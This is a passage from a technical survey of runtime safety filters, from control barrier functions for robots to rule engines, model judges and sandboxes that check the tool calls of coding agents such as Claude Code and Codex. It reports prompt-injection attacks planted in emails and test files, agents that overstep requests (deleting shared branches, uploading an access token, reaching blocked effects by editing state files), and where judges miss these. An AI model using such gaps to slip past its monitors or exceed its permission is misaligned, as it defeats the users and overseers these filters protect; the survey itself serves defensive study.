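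Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, 2025) studied these points for agents that would reach their goal from anywhere without the filter. They proved that the filter creates undesired equilibria only on the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, and that their positions do not depend on the choice of h or α, so a designer can't remove them by retuning either one.

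How much a stuck point matters depends on its type. A saddle, like the one at the pillar, traps only machines that approach along exactly the wrong path, so a small disturbance usually frees them. An attractor draws in every machine that starts in some region around it. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues proved that saddles outnumber attractors by exactly one, provided that every stuck point is one or the other. So there is always at least one stuck point, and the best outcome is a single saddle. They also give an example of a non-convex obstacle that produces an attractor no matter which goal-reaching controller the agent uses.

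For other obstacles, changing the agent can help. In an experiment with a circular obstacle, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) started with a controller that left some trajectories stuck at an attractor. After the controller was trained with the filter in place, every trajectory reached the goal. Judging from the paths, one unstable stuck point appeared to remain, as the theory predicts.

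A CBF filter can also make one variable grow without limit while keeping the system within its safety constraint. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with a system of three variables, in which the filter had to keep the first from becoming negative. The original controller already did this while bringing all three to rest, but the filter intervened because the first variable was falling faster than the CBF condition allows. The intervention did little harm in one version of the system, but in the other it made the third variable grow without limit. They conclude that a designer must not use a CBF filter in the second case.

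The cause lies in the variables that h leaves out. The machine stays under control if these variables settle by themselves while the filter holds h at its limit. Otherwise, the filter may use the machine's only control input to protect h, leaving nothing to stabilise the other variables. For linear systems with a single control input, Choi and colleagues show that they can guarantee bounded behaviour only when the omitted variables are stable on their own.

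The second example is a pole balanced on a cart, where the filter must keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. A simple CBF filter did so, but the cart kept drifting away. A controller designed to steady the cart as well fixed the problem when the permitted rate of decrease, which corresponds to α, was 10, but failed when it was 2. Adding a second control, a motor at the pole's joint, also allowed the system to meet both requirements.

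Even very simple systems can behave this way. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems with two variables, a stable controller and one straight-line limit. In some of these systems, every starting point leads back to the target, whatever the value of α, but in others the filter creates a saddle point on the limit, and some trajectories diverge without crossing the limit.

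In the second group, α determines which starting points recover. In one lightly damped example with α = 0.20, only trajectories that start inside a closed loop return to the target, and those that start just outside it escape. At α ≈ 0.30 the loop reaches the saddle, and at higher values it disappears, although some starting points still fail to recover. Retuning α can therefore change how many trajectories reach the target, although it cannot move a stuck point. A low α caused trouble in both this example and the cart-pole experiment, even though it is usually the cautious choice because it makes the filter intervene early.

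### Reachability, predictive filters and Simplex

Three other filters for continuous motion differ in how much they compute at design time and how much at the moment of decision, and in which parts of the model they rely on.

| Filter | Prepared in advance | Calculated at each step | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | A formula for h, with proof that it is valid | A small quadratic program | The immediate effect of each control on h |
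| Reachability | The best achievable margin from every state | A look-up, or a quadratic program that uses this margin as h | All future motion under the best controls and the worst disturbances |
| Predictive | A small set of states known to be safe | A path from the next state to that set | Motion along the path |
| Simplex | A backup controller and a region where it is safe | A test, followed by a switch if the test fails | The next state, and all later motion under the backup controller |

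Reachability analysis computes a value function that gives, for each state, the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it uses the best possible controls from then on. States with a non-negative value form the largest safe set the model allows. For the braking car, the value is d − v²/2b, the gap that remains after an emergency stop. Reachability analysis thus computes the kind of h that an engineer would otherwise have to find.

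The calculation is limited to about six state variables and is too slow to repeat whenever a robot sees new surroundings. To avoid repeating it, Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trained neural networks to predict the value function. The value can never exceed the current distance to an obstacle, so the networks learn only a non-negative correction, which the program subtracts from the measured distance. For the car, that correction would be v²/2b. Even a badly wrong network therefore cannot classify the inside of a detected obstacle as safe, but it can still cause the robot to brake too late.

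In tests on ground robots and drones, these filters and planners avoided collisions better than methods based on geometry or hand-designed functions. To handle systems too large for the grid calculation, Derajić replaced it with a search over sequences of extreme controls, such as full throttle or full braking, and used the results to train networks for systems with up to 13 state variables. The networks' outputs are only candidates for h, because training does not prove that they satisfy the CBF condition everywhere.

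At each step, a predictive filter looks for a path that obeys all constraints for the next T seconds and ends in a backup set, where the machine can remain safely. It therefore doesn't need a description of the whole safe set. Hobbs and colleagues note that small backup sets are much easier to find than large ones. For a spacecraft near another, the backup set can consist of certain elliptical orbits around the other craft, which need no thrust. A longer path makes more states acceptable but requires more computation. The filter checks the path only at separate moments, so a violation could in principle occur between them.

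Some predictive filters simulate only a few fixed manoeuvres. Auto GCAS simulates one, and a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft simulates nine. A popular rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then execute it. This keeps overrides rare, but the filter has to calculate how late it can safely wait. In 1995, engineers working on Auto GCAS asked pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

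Other predictive filters re-optimise the whole path at every step. They can find escape routes that no fixed manoeuvre would provide, but they need much more computing power. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) reports that sensor noise or effects missing from the model often leave the optimisation with no path that meets every constraint. The filter then has to relax some constraints or fall back on an earlier plan.

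Simplex makes the simplest runtime decision of the four. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that looks one step ahead and executes the backup controller's action whenever the proposed action would take the machine out of the safe set. This set contains only states from which that backup controller can keep the machine safe, so it may be much smaller than the one reachability analysis would find.

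Near the edge of the safe set, a Simplex filter may alternate rapidly between its two controllers, which wears out motors and is unpleasant for passengers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to keep the backup controller active until a separate release condition holds. This can greatly reduce performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) tested a filter for a wheeled robot that follows a path, and the backup controller had to stay active for 12.45 seconds after each switch. The filter kept the robot within 0.9 metres of its path, as intended, but it switched sooner than necessary because its estimate of the safe region was cautious.

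Researchers disagree about which design suits machines with little computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex, arguing that CBF filters require a lot of computation and are prone to the same rapid switching, or chatter. Hobbs and colleagues instead associate chatter with Simplex and consider CBF filters smoother, though they agree that CBF filters generally need more computation. The motor experiment by Wabersich and colleagues suggests that a CBF filter for a linear system can need very little computation at runtime when engineers solve the quadratic program in advance for every region of the state space. For larger or strongly nonlinear machines, finding a valid h is usually harder, and Simplex avoids this task if a trustworthy backup controller already exists.

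## Rule-based filters on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. A filter checks each call by comparing the tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and an amount, with a set of rules. Tool calls have no equations of motion, so the filter's world model instead describes what the tool will do with those arguments, which person or file each name refers to, and how the agent obtained each value.

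### One payment through a rule engine

Shawn Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user. It has three rules:

- The total it transfers to any one recipient in a day must not exceed a cap c.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.
- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.

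Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent $300 to the user's landlord today. It now proposes to transfer another $250. The rule engine keeps a counter for each recipient and day. It looks up the landlord's counter and tests whether

spent + amount ≤ c.

The sum is 550, so the engine blocks the call and leaves the counter at 300. If the assistant then proposes a $200 payment, the sum is exactly 500, and the engine allows the payment and raises the counter. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own dates could give itself a new allowance at any time.

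The revocation rule needs only one bit of memory. An engine can check both rules exactly, as long as its counters, clock and revocation record are correct.

The engine can check one part of the personal data rule exactly, by looking up the recipient in the approved list. The other part, whether the email contains personal data, depends on what the text means. A search for number patterns would find a bank card number but could miss a sentence about a colleague's illness. The filter therefore needs a judge for this part, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

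### Which rules a filter can enforce

Ray proves exactly which rules a filter of this kind can enforce. Let P be the set of action sequences that a rule accepts, and let Good(P) be the finite sequences that do not yet contain a violation. A filter is sound if the executed actions never contain a violation, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or changes anything when the agent's proposals comply with the rule. A filter enforces P if it is both. For any rule that accepts at least one sequence, the theorem states that a deterministic filter can enforce P if and only if

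P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

RA[T; Π] is the class of rules that an automaton can track using finitely many states, a fixed number of slots for values such as names, and counters, including one for each recipient or other key. T is the set of tests the automaton can perform on these values, such as comparing a sum with a cap. Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts supplied from outside the automaton, such as "this text contains personal data". The theorem assumes that these facts are always right, so it covers the personal-data rule only if whatever judges the text never errs.

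One half of the proof constructs the filter, which runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would lead to a violation. The other half shows that Schneider's limit to safety properties applies here too. If a rule is not a safety property, some infinite sequence of steps breaks it even though the agent could still comply after any finite number of those steps. A transparent filter therefore has to allow each step, and so it allows the whole unacceptable sequence.

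Under the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", for example, a transparent filter must let each proposed payment through because its confirmation may still follow. If the confirmation never comes, the money is already gone. An older theoretical monitor, the edit automaton, can enforce this rule by holding each payment back until its confirmation arrives. Ray's filter cannot hold actions back because it must decide on each one when the agent proposes it. A designer could instead write the stricter rule "no payment without an earlier confirmation". This is a safety property, and checking it requires only a record of confirmations, but it also rejects payments that someone would have confirmed later.

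Replacing an action with a good alternative can disrupt the agent's task less than blocking it, but a filter that can do both cannot enforce any more rules than one that can only block.

A rule language can also be too powerful to analyse. Ray proves that if rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero, no program can determine, for every rule set, whether it would ever block anything. The payment cap and the revocation rule avoid this problem because their counters never decrease and each check involves only one recipient or a single yes-or-no fact.

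### When blocking does harm

In the theorem, a block is an action with no effect on the outside world, so it can never break a safety rule. Ray notes that this leaves out delays, retries and changes in the agent's memory, and that a refusal the agent can see may change what it proposes next.

Blocking can also do harm by stopping a task halfway. Suppose an agent rebooks a flight by cancelling the old reservation and then buying a new ticket. If the filter allows the cancellation but blocks the purchase because it exceeds a spending cap, the traveller is left without a seat even though the agent obeyed every rule. The filter's fallback action, doing nothing, was safe according to the specification, which did not include the traveller's need for a seat.

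One remedy, examined in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), is to check an agent's whole plan before any of its calls run. The filter can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or send it back to the agent for revision. On 128 synthetic plans, it chose the right response 64% of the time, compared with 37% for a version that used only rules. This works only if the agent can write out its plan in advance, and many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

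Experiments disagree about whether blocking helps or hurts task success. Ray ran a small agent through 949 simulated episodes with and without a judge as the filter. A strict judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Dantas and colleagues review a study in which filters blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

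Reddy, Challaram and Basu found in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) that blocking tool calls can raise task success. Their agent handled simulated customer service for an airline. The tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written rules forbade it, such as cancelling a ticket that was not eligible for cancellation. A task counted as a success only if the database was correct at the end. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

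The filter consisted of four rules that compared proposed changes with the database and gave the agent a reason for each refusal. With the filter, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

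Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the rule on cancellations. An audit of the filter's decisions found that this rule had blocked 161 calls, all of which were agent errors. It was particularly useful in a task where the customer lied to obtain a cancellation, because it relied on the database instead of the customer's story. The baggage rule was much worse, as only two of the 42 calls it blocked were errors. The filter also could not make the agent recover from a refusal. In one task the agent kept getting the same refusals and failed all five attempts.

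These results are compatible with Ray's. A forbidden cancellation would have ruined the task anyway, so blocking it did no harm and gave the agent another chance. Ray's strict judge, however, stopped so many calls that it also obstructed legitimate work. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from adding a filter in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests. They also wrote and tested their rules on the same airline tasks. Some of the gain may come from the reasons the filter gave rather than from the blocks.

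### Five designs and what they remember

To enforce Ray's payment cap, the filter must keep a record of earlier transfers. Working systems differ in how much history they keep and in how their rules refer to it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is any transfer of money, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider. People can write the rules by hand or have a language model write them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for robots, about 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards.

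*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lists the calls an agent may make and blocks all others. A language model writes the list from the user's request and updates it as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes adding permission to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that recipient.

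A model that writes rules while reading other people's emails could follow an instruction planted in one of them. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that answers questions of formal logic, to compare each new list of rules with the old one. If the new list permits nothing extra, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval from a person or a preset rule. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, only 6% of updates needed approval. The solver guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval. It does not protect against a harmful call that the list already permits, or against someone approving the wrong update.

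*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. One rule lets a shop's assistant view the details of an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email address and the order belongs to that customer. To check this, Agent-C records the inputs and outputs of every call and queries the shop's database. If a proposed call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one. This raised the share of tasks completed in compliance with the rules from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

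*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each call and its context to a fixed set of records, each with only a few possible values. One record shows whether the current task permits the tool, another whether the agent still needs an approval from an earlier step, and another where an argument came from. Because the number of combinations is finite, a solver can search all of them before deployment for one where the rules would violate a stated security requirement. When it finds none, the developers freeze the rules. At runtime the filter only fills in the records and applies the rules.

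*Tether* tracks how sensitive each file is. In its main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory, and then repeats the upload command. A filter that checked only the command would have to treat both uploads alike, because the commands are identical. Tether labels the inventory "sensitive" and passes this label on to the report when the agent copies the file, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second. It would still block the second upload if the data had passed through any number of intermediate files.

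| Design | What its rules describe | What it remembers | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | A trigger, a check and an enforcement | Mainly the current call | Stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | Permitted tools and arguments | Earlier results, through updates to the list | Cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% |
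| Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues | The required order of calls | Inputs, outputs and relevant database facts | Raised rule compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| ActGov, Zhang and colleagues | Conditions on a fixed set of records | Selected facts about earlier steps | Reduced successful attacks while preserving task success |
| Tether, *Tether* | Permitted actions and flows of labelled data | Labels for files and for what the agent has read | Blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 4.7% of harmless runs |

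These figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Kamath and colleagues compared AgentSpec and Agent-C directly, using models with freely available weights. The models complied with the rules 38% of the time without a filter, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The tasks came from customer service, where many rules concern the order of steps, and Agent-C's language can express such rules directly.

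Tether got its perfect score on a set of 344 attacks that excluded those using background programs or databases, which Tether could not yet follow in detail. Its developers also refined the rule set by running it on benchmark traces, so the test does not show how well the same rules would work on unfamiliar tasks.

### What a tool really does

A rule about emailing strangers is easy to apply to a "send email" tool, because the tool has a separate argument for the recipient. Designers call such tools typed. Many coding agents instead use a shell, a single tool that runs any command the agent writes. If the command starts a script, the command's text doesn't show which files the script will read or what it will send over the network.

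Tether therefore observes what a command does. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, a kind of sandbox, and holds back outgoing network requests. It also records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 basic actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rule set permits all of these actions, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

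The proofs about Tether's rule set begin with these basic actions. If the translation misses an effect, the proofs remain valid but data can still leak. The developers therefore tested the translation separately, partly by having another language model try to get past the filter in ten simulated tasks. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% against the first version to zero against the third, after the developers fixed the gaps the attacks revealed.

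When the translation is uncertain, Tether uses the worst case. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them. This makes it less likely to miss a leak but causes some false blocks. For example, when an agent searches every file for a word, Tether treats the agent as having read the secret files too and may block its later actions. Such reads caused 17 of the 74 false blocks in the tests.

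### Who "Bob" is and where a value came from

In the AgentSpec example, Bob is the user's son, but a new colleague might also be called Bob. The rule relies on a function that decides whether the recipient is a family member. If that function checks only the first name, the filter will approve a payment to the colleague without asking the user, even though it has applied its rule correctly. File names can also be ambiguous because one file may have several names, and an early version of Tether failed to track some files with a second name.

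The filter may also need an argument's provenance, meaning where the agent got it. A payment to an account number the user typed is very different from a payment to one found in a stranger's email, although the two calls may look the same. ActGov has a record for provenance and others for whether the actual target matches the intended one. It computes some records directly from the system's state, but a language model fills in those that depend on understanding text, including provenance. The solver's proof covers every combination of values the records can have, but it does not show that the model entered the right ones.

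*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests rules about an agent's history on recordings from existing benchmarks. Its five general rules require approval before any risky type of action, such as deleting a file or making a payment. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, these rates were 97.4% and 79.2%. Because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, the rules flagged every risky type of action, and a list of keywords would have done just as well.

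Rules about provenance distinguished attacks from ordinary work more accurately, because the recordings contained some of the necessary information. However, outsiders can influence part of that information, since an agent's history includes text written by other people. When the researchers added misleading text to the history, a simple provenance check missed 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They repaired the check by linking each value to the look-up that produced it. The repaired check withstood the same manipulation, flagged as many attacks as before and caused no additional false alarms. The researchers only replayed recordings, so these results do not show how agents or attackers would respond to a live filter.

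Even with complete and trustworthy records, it is not always possible to tell what an action is for. Hossain and colleagues tested their filter on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which harmful and harmless requests often lead to the same tool calls. The filter and rules alone both scored 0.59 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. The filter had scored 0.95 on the synthetic plans. Tether's developers similarly estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other are beyond any formal filter, because judging them requires understanding the content. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program might add a harmful change to it, which the filter could not distinguish from an ordinary edit to a permitted file.

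## Model judges and sandboxes in deployed coding agents

Some tool calls are acceptable only if the user intended them, and no fixed rule can check that. Developers of coding agents leave these decisions to a judge, a language model that reads a proposed call and decides whether it may run. The best-documented example is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands on a programmer's computer.

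Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Constant prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Yet some actions do need attention, such as those in Anthropic's incident log, where one agent deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were working on the user's task and did more than the user intended, though neither was under attack.

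Auto mode has the judge make most of these approval decisions. It appeared in March 2026, and by November Anthropic had made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Claude Code sorts proposed tool calls into three tiers, and only the third goes to the judge. The first tier is tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files, plus any commands the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends advance approvals that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as "any Python program", because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the judge. The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows because the user can review them later through version control. The third tier is everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

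The judge works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Calls that it doesn't flag are run. If it flags a call, the model processes the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed. The second stage can only release calls that the first stopped, so it reduces false blocks but also lets through some calls that should have been blocked.

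At launch, the judge's instructions contained more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling security logs and skipping the review of shared systems. They also listed exceptions and explained how to interpret the user's intent. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user asks for it. Suppose a user writes "clean up old branches", and the agent proposes to delete every branch in the shared repository that matches a pattern. The judge should block the call, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

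The judge's input is mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own comments so that a claim such as "the user already approved this" cannot affect the judge's decision. It also removes tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. If such an instruction leads the agent to attempt a call that would send passwords to an outside address, the judge can reject the call without having read the instruction.

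With this choice of inputs, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the judge cannot distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up. When Anthropic added the agent's comments and the tool results, the judge became worse at catching overreach. When the judge saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

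The agent itself does read tool results, so a separate program scans them for planted instructions and attaches a warning when it finds something suspicious. The judge also reviews any task that the agent hands to a second agent. The second agent receives the task as if it were a user's message, so without this check everything it did would look authorised.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the original design, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code now blocks the action in such a run but lets the agent continue.

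### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of cases when it introduced auto mode.

| Cases | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

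The low false-block rate makes auto mode practical, since a programmer would soon switch off a filter that stopped one harmless call in twelve. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it is based on only 52 actions, of which the filter missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that the agent attempted in real sessions and that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

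In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the judge treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the repository's history. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by rewording the judge's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

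Anthropic considers this miss rate a large improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for those who read every request carefully.

### People and the judge on the same commands

Few people seem to read every approval request carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work in a test environment. Once in each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The judge blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

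The judge caught 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers caught six that the judge allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and neither caught 110. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The judge's rate did not change with the length of the session.

The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers have with their own work. But users outside the experiment behaved similarly. By August, they were approving 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task. People apparently do examine a proposal when the decision is larger and comes up less often. Another limit of the experiment is that it counted only dangerous commands, so a judge that blocked everything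 would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task.

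In one customer account from *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks every call by hand when a session touches production systems. Anthropic also recommends manual checks for high-stakes changes.

### A test with ambiguous instructions

An independent test produced far worse figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks that involved running and maintaining software systems. Each task made the user's goal clear but left unclear which targets the agent could touch, how far the damage might spread or how risky the action was. The agent proposed 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers compared the outcome of each with a reference answer.

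Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows without consulting the judge. Among the 160 actions that the judge did examine, it blocked 29.7% of the unacceptable ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so on these tasks a block was almost no indication of whether the user had authorised the action.

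The gap between 17% and 81% comes partly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that somebody had noticed and objected to, which favours overreach that is easy to recognise. The commands in its August experiment were obviously dangerous. Ji and colleagues wrote every task so that the user's messages, the judge's main evidence of consent, would not make clear what the agent was allowed to do. They attribute the difference to this choice of tasks and see no contradiction with Anthropic's results. Ordinary programming presumably contains both clear and ambiguous requests, and neither test measures the proportion.

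The two tests also count misses differently. A dangerous command such as a mass deletion can be recognised from its text, but in the ambiguous tasks an ordinary-looking command counts as a miss if it reaches one more server than the reference answer permits. The 81.0% figure covers the whole system, including actions that no judge examined, while Anthropic's 17% covers overreaching actions that its pipeline was supposed to catch.

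Those unexamined actions matter most in the group of tasks that asked the agent to clean up leftover files and resources, where the miss rate was 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool was not available, the agents got the same effect by editing the files that record the state of the system. Auto mode's design assumes that dangerous actions go through the shell. It exempts project edits because the user can review them later, but that reason is less convincing for a file that controls a running system than for source code.

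Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version, and Anthropic has since narrowed this gap. The judge now reviews edits to certain protected files. It also reviews the step in which the agent commits or publishes a change, and should block that step if the changed code would leak secrets when it runs. Other edits inside the project still skip the judge.

A fair test of consent has to hold the action constant and vary only the permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark in which the same operation appears with and without valid authorisation. It found that many blocks came from failed reviews, not from correct refusals. Repairing the format of the judges' answers made their decisions usable again but also changed which authorised requests got through. A second reviewer removed some errors but also rejected some valid permissions.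 Claude Code also blocks a call when it cannot read the judge's answer. This is a sensible precaution, but a test that measured only blocked attacks would count such blocks as correct judgements.

### What the judge has to know about the user's environment

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the judge might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the judge had too little context about the user's environment. Missing context about the environment is a gap in the filter's world model. For example, pushing code to a private repository that belongs to the user's team is routine, but pushing it to a public one leaks it.

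Tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provide evidence that this knowledge matters. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether the project contains unsaved work, and the judge's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the judge caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic stresses that these attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the 7% does not measure the miss rate in normal use.

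Claude Code now collects some of these facts itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and passes the result to the judge. The judge still lacks other facts. If the agent proposes to delete a folder named by a variable whose value is not in the judge's input, the judge cannot determine what would be deleted. It is instructed to block the call until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it.

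By default, the judge trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories set up for it when the session began. A user or administrator has to list the company's other servers, storage and services, or the judge treats them as external and blocks routine work. Missing information can therefore cause the judge to block safe actions as well as miss harmful ones, and Anthropic advises users to treat repeated refusals as a sign that the judge lacks information about their infrastructure.

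Even a user's instructions can drop out of the judge's input. If a user writes "don't push", the judge should block every attempt to publish code until the user lifts the ban. But Claude Code does not store the ban as a rule; the judge rereads it in the conversation each time. When a long conversation is shortened to save space, the message may disappear. Users who need a guarantee have to write a fixed rule, of the kind rule engines enforce. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro, for instance, use such rules to forbid the most dangerous commands and let the judge decide the rest.

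### Limiting effects instead of predicting them

A sandbox lets a command run but limits what it can reach, so it relies much less on prediction than a judge, which has to predict what the command will do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the standard mode for local work lets the agent read files, edit those in its workspace and run routine commands there. A stricter mode allows only reading, and a third mode removes all limits. Network access is off unless someone turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

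The operating system enforces these limits, and every program the agent starts inherits them. Suppose the agent runs a project's tests, and one of the test files contains a hidden instruction to upload the user's documents. A judge that read only the command "run the tests" would approve it. In the sandbox, the upload fails because the test program has no network connection.

Codex must request approval to go beyond its sandbox. A person can answer these requests, or the user can pass them to the judge described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The judge examines only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the workspace. Unlike Anthropic's judge, it receives relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. This gives it more evidence about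 the environment but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

OpenAI calls the judge "not a deterministic security guarantee" and treats the sandbox as the main protection. If too many routine actions need approval, OpenAI recommends letting the agent use the specific folders and commands involved before changing the judge to approve more.

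In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, compared the two products by running 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with the judge on and 19.03% with full access. These figures are weak evidence of how well the judges work. Even without auto mode, the newest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks. Full access in Codex also removes the sandbox, so the sandbox may account for part of the difference between the two Codex rates.

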